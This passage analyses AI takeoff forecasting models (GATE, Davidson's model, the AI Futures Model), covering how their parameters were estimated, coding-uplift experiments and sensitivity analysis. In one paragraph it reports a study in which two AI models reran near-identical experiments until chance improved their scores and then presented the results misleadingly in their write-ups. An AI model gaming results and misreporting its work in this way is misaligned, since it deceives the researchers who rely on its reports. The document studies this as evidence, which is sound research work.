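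The modellers then correct the results by hand. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He also shortened many of the slow takeoffs, because the model leaves out that AI may speed up chip research and production. To allow for unforeseen bottlenecks, he gave a quarter of the runs a minimum takeoff of six months. These corrections are sensible, but they mean that the published forecasts also depend on the modellers' judgement about what the model omits.

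The table compares the three models. The omissions are ones that the modellers themselves have pointed out.

| | Davidson's model (2023) | GATE (2025) | AI Futures Model (as revised in August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Estimate the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them | Explore how AI automation and economic growth affect each other | Forecast when AI will automate coding and AI research, and how soon superintelligence will follow |
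| **Number of parameters** | Not directly comparable; the main groups cover compute for full automation, the size of the gap, growth in investment, returns to research, and bottlenecks | 35 adjustable, plus 5 inputs for the add-ons | 33 in February 2026, before the latest revision |
| **Outputs** | Length of takeoff; paths of software, hardware, training spending and GDP | World output, consumption, investment, largest training run, share of tasks automated, hardware and software efficiency | Probability distributions for the dates of the Automated Coder and later milestones; paths of AI capability and coding uplift |
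| **Policy levers** | No specific policies; users can change the assumed growth in investment | Caps on training runs, taxes on hardware, taxes or subsidies for AI research | Reductions in the compute available for AI development |
| **Omissions** | Data; delays in deploying AI; milestones such as superhuman persuasion | Data; competition between companies; wages and prices; technological progress outside AI; new kinds of work; differences between manual and cognitive tasks | Data as a separate input; automation of chip research and production; effects of the wider economy on AI progress |

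## Parameters that nobody can measure yet

GATE and the AI Futures Model have far fewer parameters than the hundreds that Levins expected in a brute-force model, and several of them are quick to look up. But his objection also covered parameters that are slow to measure or badly defined. One has to trace individual parameter values back to their evidence to find out how far that part of the objection applies to AI models.

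The appendix to *GATE* gives a default, a range and a reason for almost every input. Some defaults are direct measurements, and some are measurements from another setting, such as computer chess. Others are calculated from guesses. A few are for quantities that nobody can observe until AI has automated nearly all work or algorithms have nearly stopped improving.

| Parameter in GATE | Default | Range | Origin of the default |
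|---|---|---|---|
| World output per year | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion | Measurement: World Bank statistics |
| Human labour force | 3.6 billion | 3.4–3.8 billion | Measurement: World Bank statistics |
| Operations per year per dollar of chips | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | Measurement: speed and price of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Substitution between labour tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Another setting: estimates for the economy as a whole |
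| Response of software progress to research spending (λ) | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | Another setting: the chess program Stockfish |
| Slowdown as software improves (φ) | 0.32 | 0.1 to 1 | Calculation from the Stockfish value and an estimated ratio |
| Productivity of software research (θ) | 0.0307 | 0.001 to 1,000 | Calculation: the value that reproduces current growth |
| Compute gap, as a share of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Calculation from the compute for full automation and a guess about the next decade |
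| Effective compute for full automation (T) | 10^36.5 | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Not yet observable: comparison with the brain and evolution |
| Ceiling on software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 10,000 | 50 to 100 million | Not yet observable: three rough arguments |

The AI Futures Model is also based only partly on data. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced it, describes the rest of its values as "intuitive guesses".

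### The compute needed to automate every task

No AI system can yet do every task in the economy, so Epoch AI could not measure T, the effective compute needed for full automation. It took GATE's default of 10^36.5 operations from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. GATE's default is about three trillion times larger, and the difference comes from assumptions about how much more computation developers need than a growing brain does.

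The range is also very wide. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers would have to multiply that by 20 million to reach the bottom of the range and by two quadrillion to reach the top.

Forecasts based on the brain predate GATE, and the AI Futures Project thinks they have done surprisingly well compared with other forecasts of their time. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's median was 2050, and GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters. This is a decent record for a method that ignores how AI systems work, but the dates span 40 years, and Moravec's own estimate moved by 30. The brain seems to be only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, not a way to measure T.

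New training runs can set only a lower limit on T until one produces a system that can do every job, which would set an upper limit. If developers train a system with 10²⁸ operations and it still can't do every job, they learn that T is higher than 10²⁸, which everyone using GATE's range already assumed.

Another of GATE's parameters, the compute gap, depends on T. It is the distance between the point where AI starts to automate new tasks and T, where it can do all of them, as a share of the distance from today's largest training run to T. Epoch AI guessed that substantial automation might begin after about a decade of growth, at roughly 10^30.5 operations. That leaves six factors of ten out of almost eleven, so the gap is 0.55. If T were 10^33, the same reasoning would give 0.34, which is below the range that GATE offers. A user who changes T and leaves the gap alone therefore also changes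 the guess about when automation begins.

### Research returns and identifiability

In GATE, λ determines how strongly the growth of software efficiency responds to research spending, and φ determines how much growth slows as software improves. Epoch AI took its starting value for λ from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The paper used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. It measured output by converting gains in playing strength into the hardware speed-up that would have produced the same gains. It estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and φ, which it calls β, at 0.48 (standard error 0.07).

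Epoch AI got GATE's default of 0.14 by rounding λ to 0.4 and multiplying it by 0.35, an allowance for how weakly extra money translates into extra research labour. The appendix entry cites no source for the 0.35, and it describes the 0.4 as a return on human labour, although Erdil and colleagues had counted tests. Epoch AI also used the same figure for research on computer chips, so GATE's assumption about how chip research responds to money comes partly from tests of a chess program.

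The reason for this choice is that Stockfish had by far the best data. To see why good data are so rare, suppose that research spending has grown by 20% a year and software efficiency by 30% a year, both steadily. GATE's equation divides spending to the power λ by efficiency to the power φ, and for growth to be steady both must rise equally fast:

λ × 20% = φ × 30%

The data therefore determine only the ratio of λ to φ, which is 1.5. Values of 0.3 and 0.2 fit perfectly, as do 0.6 and 0.4, or 1.5 and 1. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value. More years of data would not make the separate exponents identifiable here.

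This matters because models of takeoff are about what happens when AI suddenly adds a great deal of research effort, not when spending keeps growing at 20%. If effort rises tenfold, three models that give the same results for the past produce different initial speedups in progress: a factor of 2 when λ is 0.3, 4 when it is 0.6 and 32 when it is 1.5.

Real data are often only slightly less regular than this example. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between US productivity and the number of researchers over 67 years. They calculated that this made the 67 data points about as useful as three for separating the exponents. They couldn't rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

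Computer vision shows the same pattern and is closer to the software that matters here. An estimate based on just one figure for past progress and some loose prior assumptions gave 90% ranges of 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for φ, so each exponent is uncertain by a factor of about 20. The range for the ratio was 0.82 to 2.4, a factor of about three.

Stockfish was a better case because the number of tests went up and down instead of rising steadily with the program's efficiency. But developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, in which case some of the progress attributed to testing came from the ideas. The estimate also depends on the method. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing gives a ratio of 2.4, while the full statistical model gives 0.82.

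Epoch AI then derived φ from λ. It took the ratio for software to be about 1.25, based on several fields, and divided 0.4 by 1.25 to get 0.32. Last, it calculated the productivity constant θ. The appendix assumes that software efficiency grows by 70% a year and that the world spends $5 billion a year on software research (50,000 researchers at $100,000 each). With λ at 0.14, θ must be 0.0307 for the equation to balance.

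Epoch AI gave θ a range from 0.001 to 1,000 because small changes in the exponents change it enormously. With λ at 0.5, θ would have to be about 0.00001 to reproduce the same 70%, which is below the range. With the default exponents, a θ of 1,000 would make software efficiency grow by more than two million per cent a year at the start of the simulation, which nobody believes. The range is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the world is, since anyone who accepts the 70% and chooses a λ has already fixed θ.

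### The ceiling on software efficiency

GATE's appendix calls the ceiling on software efficiency "highly speculative" and offers three arguments for its value:

- A theoretical result about the smallest network that can fit a set of data suggests that developers could have trained a leading image classifier with about ten billion times less computation.
- A person seems to learn with about a trillion times less computation than Davidson's median estimate for human-level AI.
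- Algorithms have become about 10,000 times more efficient since 2014, and Epoch AI thought it more likely than not that they could do so again.

The default in the table of inputs is 10,000, in line with the past trend, although the accompanying text gives 100,000. The range ends at 100 million, far below what the theoretical result and the comparison with human learning suggest. There are good reasons to discount both. For example, recognising images is a narrow task, and evolution has already shaped a child's brain before the child starts learning. Still, running GATE over its full range doesn't test the values suggested by two of its three arguments. Epoch AI based the limit on algorithmic progress in an earlier interactive model on an internal poll, so using these arguments is at least an improvement.

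### How much AI speeds up coding today

Coding uplift ought to be much easier to measure than these other parameters, because programmers already use AI. Researchers can give programmers similar tasks with and without AI and compare how long they take. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025. The 57 developers submitted over 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The ten who had also taken part in the first study needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less, which correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both results are statistically compatible with no uplift, as the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less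 to 9% more for the second.

METR thinks the true effect is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The experiment was therefore losing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made this worse. Working time had become harder to define too, because some developers did other things while an AI agent worked.

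A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), filled in values for the missing tasks and developers, deliberately leaning towards high speed-ups, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. This is some evidence that selection hid a moderate effect rather than a huge one, but it depends on the developers who stayed being representative of those who left.

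Surveys at Anthropic, a leading AI company, give much higher figures. According to the AI Futures Project, the average answer was an uplift of 4 in April 2026, compared with 1.25 seven months earlier. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The modellers lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model staff were using in April was ahead of the long-term trend, and they expect that staff overestimate the benefit. One of the modellers, Daniel Kokotajlo, settled on a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months.

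The two survey results aren't strictly comparable. The earlier one is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Another survey, of 132 Anthropic engineers in late 2025, found a self-reported productivity gain of 50%, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Starting the trend from 1.5 instead of 1.25 removes one doubling. Respondents to such surveys also have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and METR's first study found that developers' estimates of this can be quite unreliable.

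METR's and Anthropic's estimates may both be roughly right for the different people they cover. Open-source developers in late 2025 were using public tools on code they knew well, while Anthropic's staff in April 2026 had a model the company had not released to the public. But a forecaster has to enter one number for a leading AI company, and uplift minus 1 doubles almost four times between an uplift of 1.2 and one of 4. At five months per doubling, the choice moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder by about 20 months.

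### The time horizon of an Automated Coder

Better measurements of today's AI wouldn't show how capable AI must be to become an Automated Coder (AC). The original AI Futures Model set that level at a particular time horizon on METR's scale. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called it a "huge weakness" of this method that nobody knows what that horizon is, or even whether it is finite.

A time horizon is finite only while AI does worse on longer tasks. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, the horizon becomes infinite. The modellers therefore think the trend should at some point bend upwards towards infinity. They add that people strongly disagree about how sharply it will bend, which can lead to vastly different forecasts.

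The definition of an AC creates a further difficulty, because two systems with the same time horizon could differ in whether they meet it. A company's choice between its programmers and its AI depends on the longest task that one copy of the AI can finish, but also on how many copies the company can afford to run, how well they work together and how costly their mistakes are. Measuring very long horizons would also require skilled people to complete tasks that take them months or years, for comparison.

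The project prefers coding uplift partly because it considers the threshold clearer. Kokotajlo estimates that threshold at an uplift of 20, and the full model implies 32 in the median case. A reader of the August post reasonably objected that no amount of uplift proves a company could do without its programmers, since AI could make them 20 times faster and still produce nothing without them. In the full model, uplift becomes very large only when AI can do almost all coding tasks, which links high uplift to replacing programmers. But this link comes from an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, and nobody has observed it.

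### Measuring research taste

Modellers are starting to replace some of their guesses with measurements. Research taste was among the vaguest quantities in the AI Futures Model when it appeared. By August 2026, Eli Lifland had raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7 to 4. The AI Futures Project attributed both changes to early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research.

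*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), an evaluation of this kind published in October, defines experimental taste by the computation that taste saves. A researcher who needs half as much serial computing time for experiments as an expert to reach the same score has twice the taste. The AI being tested designs experiments for eight research problems, and a separate AI agent writes the code. Because the coding agent is always the same, differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts provided the baseline, at least two per problem, and only the best human attempt on each problem counted.

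The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn also found that the multiplier for leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. However, when measured by the final score on the tasks instead of the computation saved, progress doubled every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The AI Futures Model treats taste as a multiplier on experiments, which is closer to measuring the computation saved, but forecasters should be wary of a trend that depends so much on the choice of scale.

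TasteVal also gives the AI its research problem, and choosing problems may be the harder part. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI models write over 90,000 research proposals based on the scientific literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches, though a good idea that nobody had in 2026 would count against a model in this comparison. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

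The quality of a research question is harder to score. For a benchmark on AI safety proposals, Anthropic used experienced researchers' judgement as the correct answer and focused on cases where they agreed. This makes the scores more reliable but leaves out contested proposals, where good taste might matter most.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the whole process at once. They asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and presented the results misleadingly in their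 write-ups.

Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data did better, but still failed to match it. Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. The 15% comes from a single task, so it isn't a good estimate of AI's progress in research generally. But it is a reason not to treat a high score for taste with a fixed coding agent, plus a high score for coding, as a measurement of how well AI does research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from AI as Normal Technology, makes a related criticism of benchmarks that cover only narrow tasks with easily verifiable results.

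### What better data could settle in time

If a government had to decide within a year whether to limit the compute used for AI development, present coding uplift is the parameter whose estimate it could do most to improve. METR has proposed shorter experiments with higher pay, which would reduce dropouts, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. AI companies are in a better position to run such experiments because they employ the people whose uplift the models include as a parameter.

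Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. The ratings are judgements, but repeating them would show which parts of the work are changing. Researchers could also measure uplift separately for each task, and similar studies could track experimental taste.

Even these quantities can change before researchers finish measuring them. METR started its second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it more than doubled in that time. Levins worried about measurements that take a lifetime, but in AI even a six-month measurement can be out of date by the time it is published.

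Estimating λ and φ separately is harder, though not hopeless. Researchers need cases where research effort changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. A company could create such cases by giving comparable teams different amounts of computing time or AI assistance, then comparing their progress. This would show the effect of doubling or perhaps tripling research effort, but not whether the same exponent holds when AI multiplies that effort by 100.

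Data available within the year would barely narrow estimates of the ceiling on software efficiency. A slowdown in progress is weak early evidence of a ceiling, because φ also slows progress. With GATE's default ceiling of 10,000, a tenfold improvement in software reduces the growth rate by 25%. Without any ceiling, raising φ by 0.11 reduces the growth rate by 22% over the same improvement. No existing data on algorithms are precise enough to distinguish the two effects, and the difference becomes large only when software is much closer to the ceiling.

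More training runs would mostly raise the lower bound on T, and the wide upper part of the range would remain uncertain until AI could do nearly everything. The problem is worse for the AC threshold, because a company will find out whether it would rather lose its programmers or its AI when it seriously faces that choice, which is too late for a policy that has to be in place beforehand.

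## How uncertain parameters affect the results

Levins' objection about measurement matters only if errors in the parameters carry through to the results. The errors sometimes largely cancel, but one bad guess can also ruin a forecast even if the modeller chose every other parameter well. The effect depends on how the model combines its parameters, how uncertain each one is, and what the user wants to know.

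### Multiplying uncertain factors

Many quantities in AI models are products. Effective compute, for example, is software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent. Suppose that a result Y is a product of several parameters, each raised to some power:

Y = x₁^(a₁) × x₂^(a₂) × x₃^(a₃) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and when independent quantities add up, so do their variances. If the errors are independent, then

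Var(log Y) = a₁² Var(log x₁) + a₂² Var(log x₂) + a₃² Var(log x₃) + …

Now let Y be the product of ten independent factors, each with exponent 1 and each uncertain by a factor of 2. This means the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of each factor's logarithm is log 2, so each true value has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the best guess. The standard deviation of log Y is then √10 × log 2, which makes Y uncertain by a factor of 2^√10, or about 9. If all ten best guesses were half the true values, the estimate of Y would be too low by a factor of 1,024, but independent errors rarely all go in the same direction.

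Because the variances add, the most uncertain factor dominates the uncertainty in Y. If one of the ten factors is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other nine by a factor of 2, Y is uncertain by a factor of 22. Measuring that factor exactly reduces this to 8, while measuring one of the others exactly reduces it only to 21. The formula also squares the exponents, so a factor with an exponent of 2 contributes as much variance as four equally uncertain factors with an exponent of 1.

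The calculation is too optimistic if the errors are related. In AI models the same few people choose most of the values, and someone who expects too much of chips may also expect too much of algorithms. Users of ready-made scenarios can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the combined uncertainty. *GATE* describes sets of parameters at their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile, which users can select on the model's website. If ten equally uncertain, independent factors are all at their 95th percentile, their product is far above its own 95th percentile. When the errors in the logarithms are normally distributed, the chance of a product that large is about one in ten million.

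An error of a factor of 9 would make a forecast of world output worthless. It matters less for a forecast of a date, which is often what AI forecasters want, because a date depends on the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year, as in the earlier example, an error of a factor of 9 in the amount needed for some milestone moves the date by about 13 months. GATE's full range for T, the effective compute needed to automate everything, spans a factor of 100 million, which corresponds to nine years at the same growth rate. The range also narrows in Davidson's results. He let the gap between partial and full automation vary over a ten-million-fold range, but the middle 80% of his takeoff lengths varied only 16-fold.

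The rule for products fails when the uncertain parameter is an exponent. In GATE, ρ describes how well extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of another. If AI does unlimited work on 90% of tasks and nobody changes jobs, the total quantity of labour grows by a factor of 10^(−1/ρ). The factor is about 35 at the default ρ of −0.65, but it ranges from 1.6 (ρ = −5) to 100,000 (ρ = −0.2) across the values GATE allows.

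Subtraction can also magnify errors, including in the kind of formula Levins complained about. In the earlier formula for two competing species, if each species has a growth rate of 1, an effect on itself of 1, and an effect on the other of 0.9, the population of species 1 is 0.53. Overestimating the effect of species 2 on species 1 by 10%, as 0.99, would cut the calculated population by 83%, to 0.09, because the result depends on a small difference between two larger numbers.

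### Finding the parameters that matter

For a model that isn't a simple product, a modeller can run the program many times with different inputs and work out how much of the variance in the output comes from each parameter. The usual measures are the Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let y be the output and xᵢ one of the parameters. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var[E(y | xᵢ)] / Var(y)

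To calculate the sensitivity index Sᵢ of a parameter xᵢ, the modeller fixes xᵢ at one value, lets all the other parameters vary and takes the average output, E(y | xᵢ). The modeller repeats this for other values of xᵢ, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of y. The result, Sᵢ, is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the exact value of xᵢ, so it is a good guide to which parameters are worth measuring.

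The total index reverses the procedure:

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | all parameters except xᵢ)] / Var(y)

To calculate Tᵢ, the modeller fixes every parameter except xᵢ, measures how much y still varies, and averages this over many settings of the other parameters. Tᵢ includes the effect of xᵢ alone and its effect in combination with other parameters. If Tᵢ is close to zero, a bad guess for xᵢ within its range has little effect on y. If Tᵢ is much larger than Sᵢ, xᵢ affects y mainly through interactions with other parameters.

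Many modellers instead change one parameter at a time and leave the rest at their best guesses. This can completely miss interactions between parameters. Suppose a company's research output equals the smaller of its supply of chips and its supply of programmers, each of which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If the modeller's best guess is 1 for both, doubling either one alone doesn't change the output. The modeller concludes that neither matters, although doubling both would double the output.

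The Sobol indices avoid this mistake. Output is 2 in one of the four equally likely cases and 1 in the rest, so its variance is 3/16. The average output is 1 with few chips and 1.5 with many, and the variance of those two averages is 1/16. S₁ is therefore one third, and by symmetry so is S₂. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction, so T₁ and T₂ are both two thirds. Models of AI takeoff contain many bottlenecks of this kind.

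Testing how uncertain parameters affect a model's results can require many runs. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) uses a method that takes N × (2k + 2) runs for k parameters and N sample points. With 33 parameters, as in the AI Futures Model of February 2026, and 1,024 sample points, the method takes 69,632 runs. On a single processor, these would take 19 hours at one second per run, but about 190 years at one day per run. Puy and colleagues suspect that very detailed models may look more accurate partly because they are too slow to test this way.

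### The three-parameter uplift model

The AI Futures Project's simple calculation of when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive is small enough to analyse by hand. As a formula,

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. With these values, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how the result changes when one of the values changes.

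| Values | Doublings needed | Months until AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift at AC of 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 15 |

Raising the uplift at AC from 20 to the full model's 32 adds less than four months to the wait. A present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, more than doubles it. The formula treats the two uplifts alike, since both are inside the logarithm, but the present uplift is much more uncertain after subtracting 1. Going from 20 to 32 multiplies the uplift minus 1 by 1.6, while going from 1.04 to 2 multiplies it by 25.

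To compare all three parameters at once, this example uses illustrative ranges. The doubling time has a mean of 5 months and a standard deviation of 1.5 months. The range within one standard deviation either way is about 13 to 32 for the uplift at AC and about 1.35 to 3.8 for the present uplift. The wait then has a standard deviation of 10.7 months. The first-order indices are 49% for the present uplift, 35% for the doubling time and 11% for the uplift at AC, and interactions account for the other 5%. Learning the present uplift exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the wait to roughly 7.7 months, while learning the uplift at AC exactly would only reduce it to 10.2 months.

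A funder who can pay for only one study should fund a measurement of present uplift. Repeating the study a few months later with the same method would also give the doubling time. This works even if people overstate uplift, as long as they overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor in both rounds, because that factor cancels out of the growth rate.

This result weakens Levins' objection, because the parameter that researchers can't yet measure, the uplift at AC, hardly affects the forecast as long as it stays within the assumed range. If companies kept their programmers until uplift reached 1,000, which is outside that range, the wait would be 50 months.

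### Published sensitivity analyses

The original version of the AI Futures Model relied on METR's time horizon, and its results depended much more on a parameter that is hard to measure: how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted date of the AC from 2028 to 2049.

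Kokotajlo tried a milder change, replacing accelerating growth in the time horizon with steady exponential growth and keeping his other parameters fixed. The AC then arrived five years later, in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. If he also assumed the time horizon doubles every four months, as it recently had, the date was 2030. But he wasn't sure he should keep the other parameters fixed. Changing one parameter at a time can produce a combination of values that nobody believes. In this case, someone who expects steady growth interprets time horizons differently, and so might also choose a different horizon for the AC.

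The AI Futures Project also sorted its runs by outcome to see which features occurred together. In 17% of all runs, better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share was 35% among runs with a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC) in 2027. Part of this difference arises because the modellers assumed that coding and research taste are correlated.

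Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter alternative for METR comes with a better kind of analysis. He varied each parameter while drawing all the others at random from their ranges, and plotted the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. This is close to the calculation behind a first-order Sobol index, with medians in place of averages. Two parameters mattered most:

- β, which sets how much harder software progress becomes as software improves. Kwa let it vary from 0.3 to 1. Even at 0.9, the median year was 2034.
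- 1/v, which sets how much AI has to improve to automate more tasks. At 3.6, going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa's range was 1.5 to 4.2, and values up to 3.6 did not push the median year into 2036.

Kwa concluded that only high values of both parameters together would delay 99% automation beyond 2036. The other parameters had modest effects. The relative importance of labour and compute in research, which he had expected readers to worry about, made little difference because both grow quickly in the model. However, his ranges were "basically educated guesses" drawn from other forecasting models and from asking people, and a sensitivity analysis can't show that a range is too narrow.

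Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 10,000-sample Monte Carlo analysis of Davidson's model and what it calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis" of the parameters. The Monte Carlo analysis gave an 89% probability of full economic automation before 2100. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could fully automate cognitive labour, and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. That differs from the 2.9 years mentioned earlier, presumably because Epoch AI and Davidson ran different versions of the inputs. Epoch AI also tried a lower range for the compute that full automation requires, with a median of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶. This moved the median date of full automation roughly a decade earlier, to around the end of 2033.

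*GATE* mentions that one could do a sensitivity analysis. It names the compute needed for automation, the cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly, and the gap between the private and social returns to research as highly uncertain inputs, but does not rank them by their effect on the results.

None of these analyses reports total Sobol indices, although computing them would take less than a day for a model that runs in a second. The analyses therefore show which parameters matter on their own, but little about how parameters interact.

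### Sloppy models

The best reply to Levins comes from models of living cells. Systems biologists model networks of proteins that activate and suppress one another, using equations with dozens of reaction rates that are hard to measure inside a cell. One such model, by Kevin Brown and colleagues, has 48 parameters and describes how a line of rat cells responds to growth factors. Brown's team adjusted all 48 together, rather than measuring each separately, until the model matched 68 data points from 14 experiments.

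After fitting, every parameter was still uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the model predicted within narrow ranges how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of its predictions. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) investigates why this happens and how common it is.

A model can make exact predictions even when its parameters are very uncertain. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, the data depend only on their product, and that product is 12. Then a could be 1 and b 12, or a could be 100 and b 0.12. The data barely constrain either parameter, but any prediction that also depends only on the product is exact. Gutenkunst and colleagues call a combination of parameters stiff if changing it strongly affects the model's behaviour, as changing the product does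 here, and sloppy if changing it makes little difference, as when a doubles and b halves.

They examined 17 published models with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. For each model they measured how much the predicted amounts of all the molecules changed over time when the parameters moved away from their published values. They called the average squared change χ² and calculated the matrix

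H_jk = ∂²χ² / (∂ log θ_j ∂ log θ_k)

where θ_j and θ_k are any two parameters. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the stiff and sloppy combinations, and each eigenvalue shows how strongly the model responds to one of them. The distance that a combination can move before the behaviour changes by a given amount is proportional to 1/√(eigenvalue).

All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest combination of parameters could change over a thousand times more than the stiffest for the same change in the model's behaviour. Fitting a model to data determines the stiff combinations but leaves the sloppy ones uncertain. If the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations, they can be accurate even though nobody knows the individual parameters. Levins thought many of the measurements would take biologists a lifetime,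 but they may not need most of them for these models.

However, Gutenkunst and colleagues also found that measuring parameters one at a time works badly. One prediction of the rat-cell model depends on 24 of the 48 parameters. They calculated that separate measurements of all 24 would have to be accurate to within about 25% to make this prediction as precise as it was with the collective fit. If a biologist measured 23 of them precisely but knew the last only to within a 1,000-fold range, the prediction would probably be useless. This was the case when the poorly known parameter was any one of about 18 of the 24. Every parameter in that test was better known than it had been after the fit, but the errors no longer compensated for one another.

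This is a problem for AI takeoff models, because modellers estimate most of the parameters separately, from sources as different as a chess program and the human brain. They do fit a few values together, and each such fit fixes one stiff combination of parameters. For example, Epoch AI chose the productivity of software research so that GATE reproduces current growth, and the AI Futures Project chooses parts of its automation curve to match today's uplift and its rate of increase.

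### Whether takeoff forecasts resemble the data

Fitting the parameters collectively helps only with predictions that resemble the data. The new experiments on the rat cells involved the same proteins and reactions as the old ones, with one branch of the network blocked. If a prediction depends on a combination of parameters that had no effect on the original data, the fit doesn't constrain that combination. Gutenkunst and colleagues point out that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model.

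METR's eight-parameter model can show which AI forecasts meet this condition. In that model, uplift covers all AI research work, not only coding, and it equals 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. It follows from the model's equations that

uplift − 1 = (effective compute / E)^v

where E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks. If effective compute grows steadily at a rate g, uplift minus 1 doubles every (log 2)/(v × g) years. This is the same pattern of growth as in the three-parameter formula. Repeated measurements of uplift would reveal the product of v and g without revealing either one. As long as growth stays steady, a forecaster needs only the product.

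By contrast, estimating v and g separately leaves a wide range of possible doubling times for uplift minus 1. Kwa's starting assumptions are that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With his range for 1/v, the doubling time would be between 5 and 14 months. A good series of uplift measurements could narrow that range even if the arguments about v remained unsettled.

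But takeoff begins when AI speeds up its own development, so g stops being constant. How fast g then rises depends on β and on how much extra research effort speeds up progress. We can learn little about each of these parameters from steady past growth. In the earlier example, pairs of λ and φ that fitted the past equally well gave predictions that differed by a factor of 16 for the initial effect of a tenfold increase in research effort. The forecast therefore depends strongly on a parameter combination that was sloppy for the historical data.

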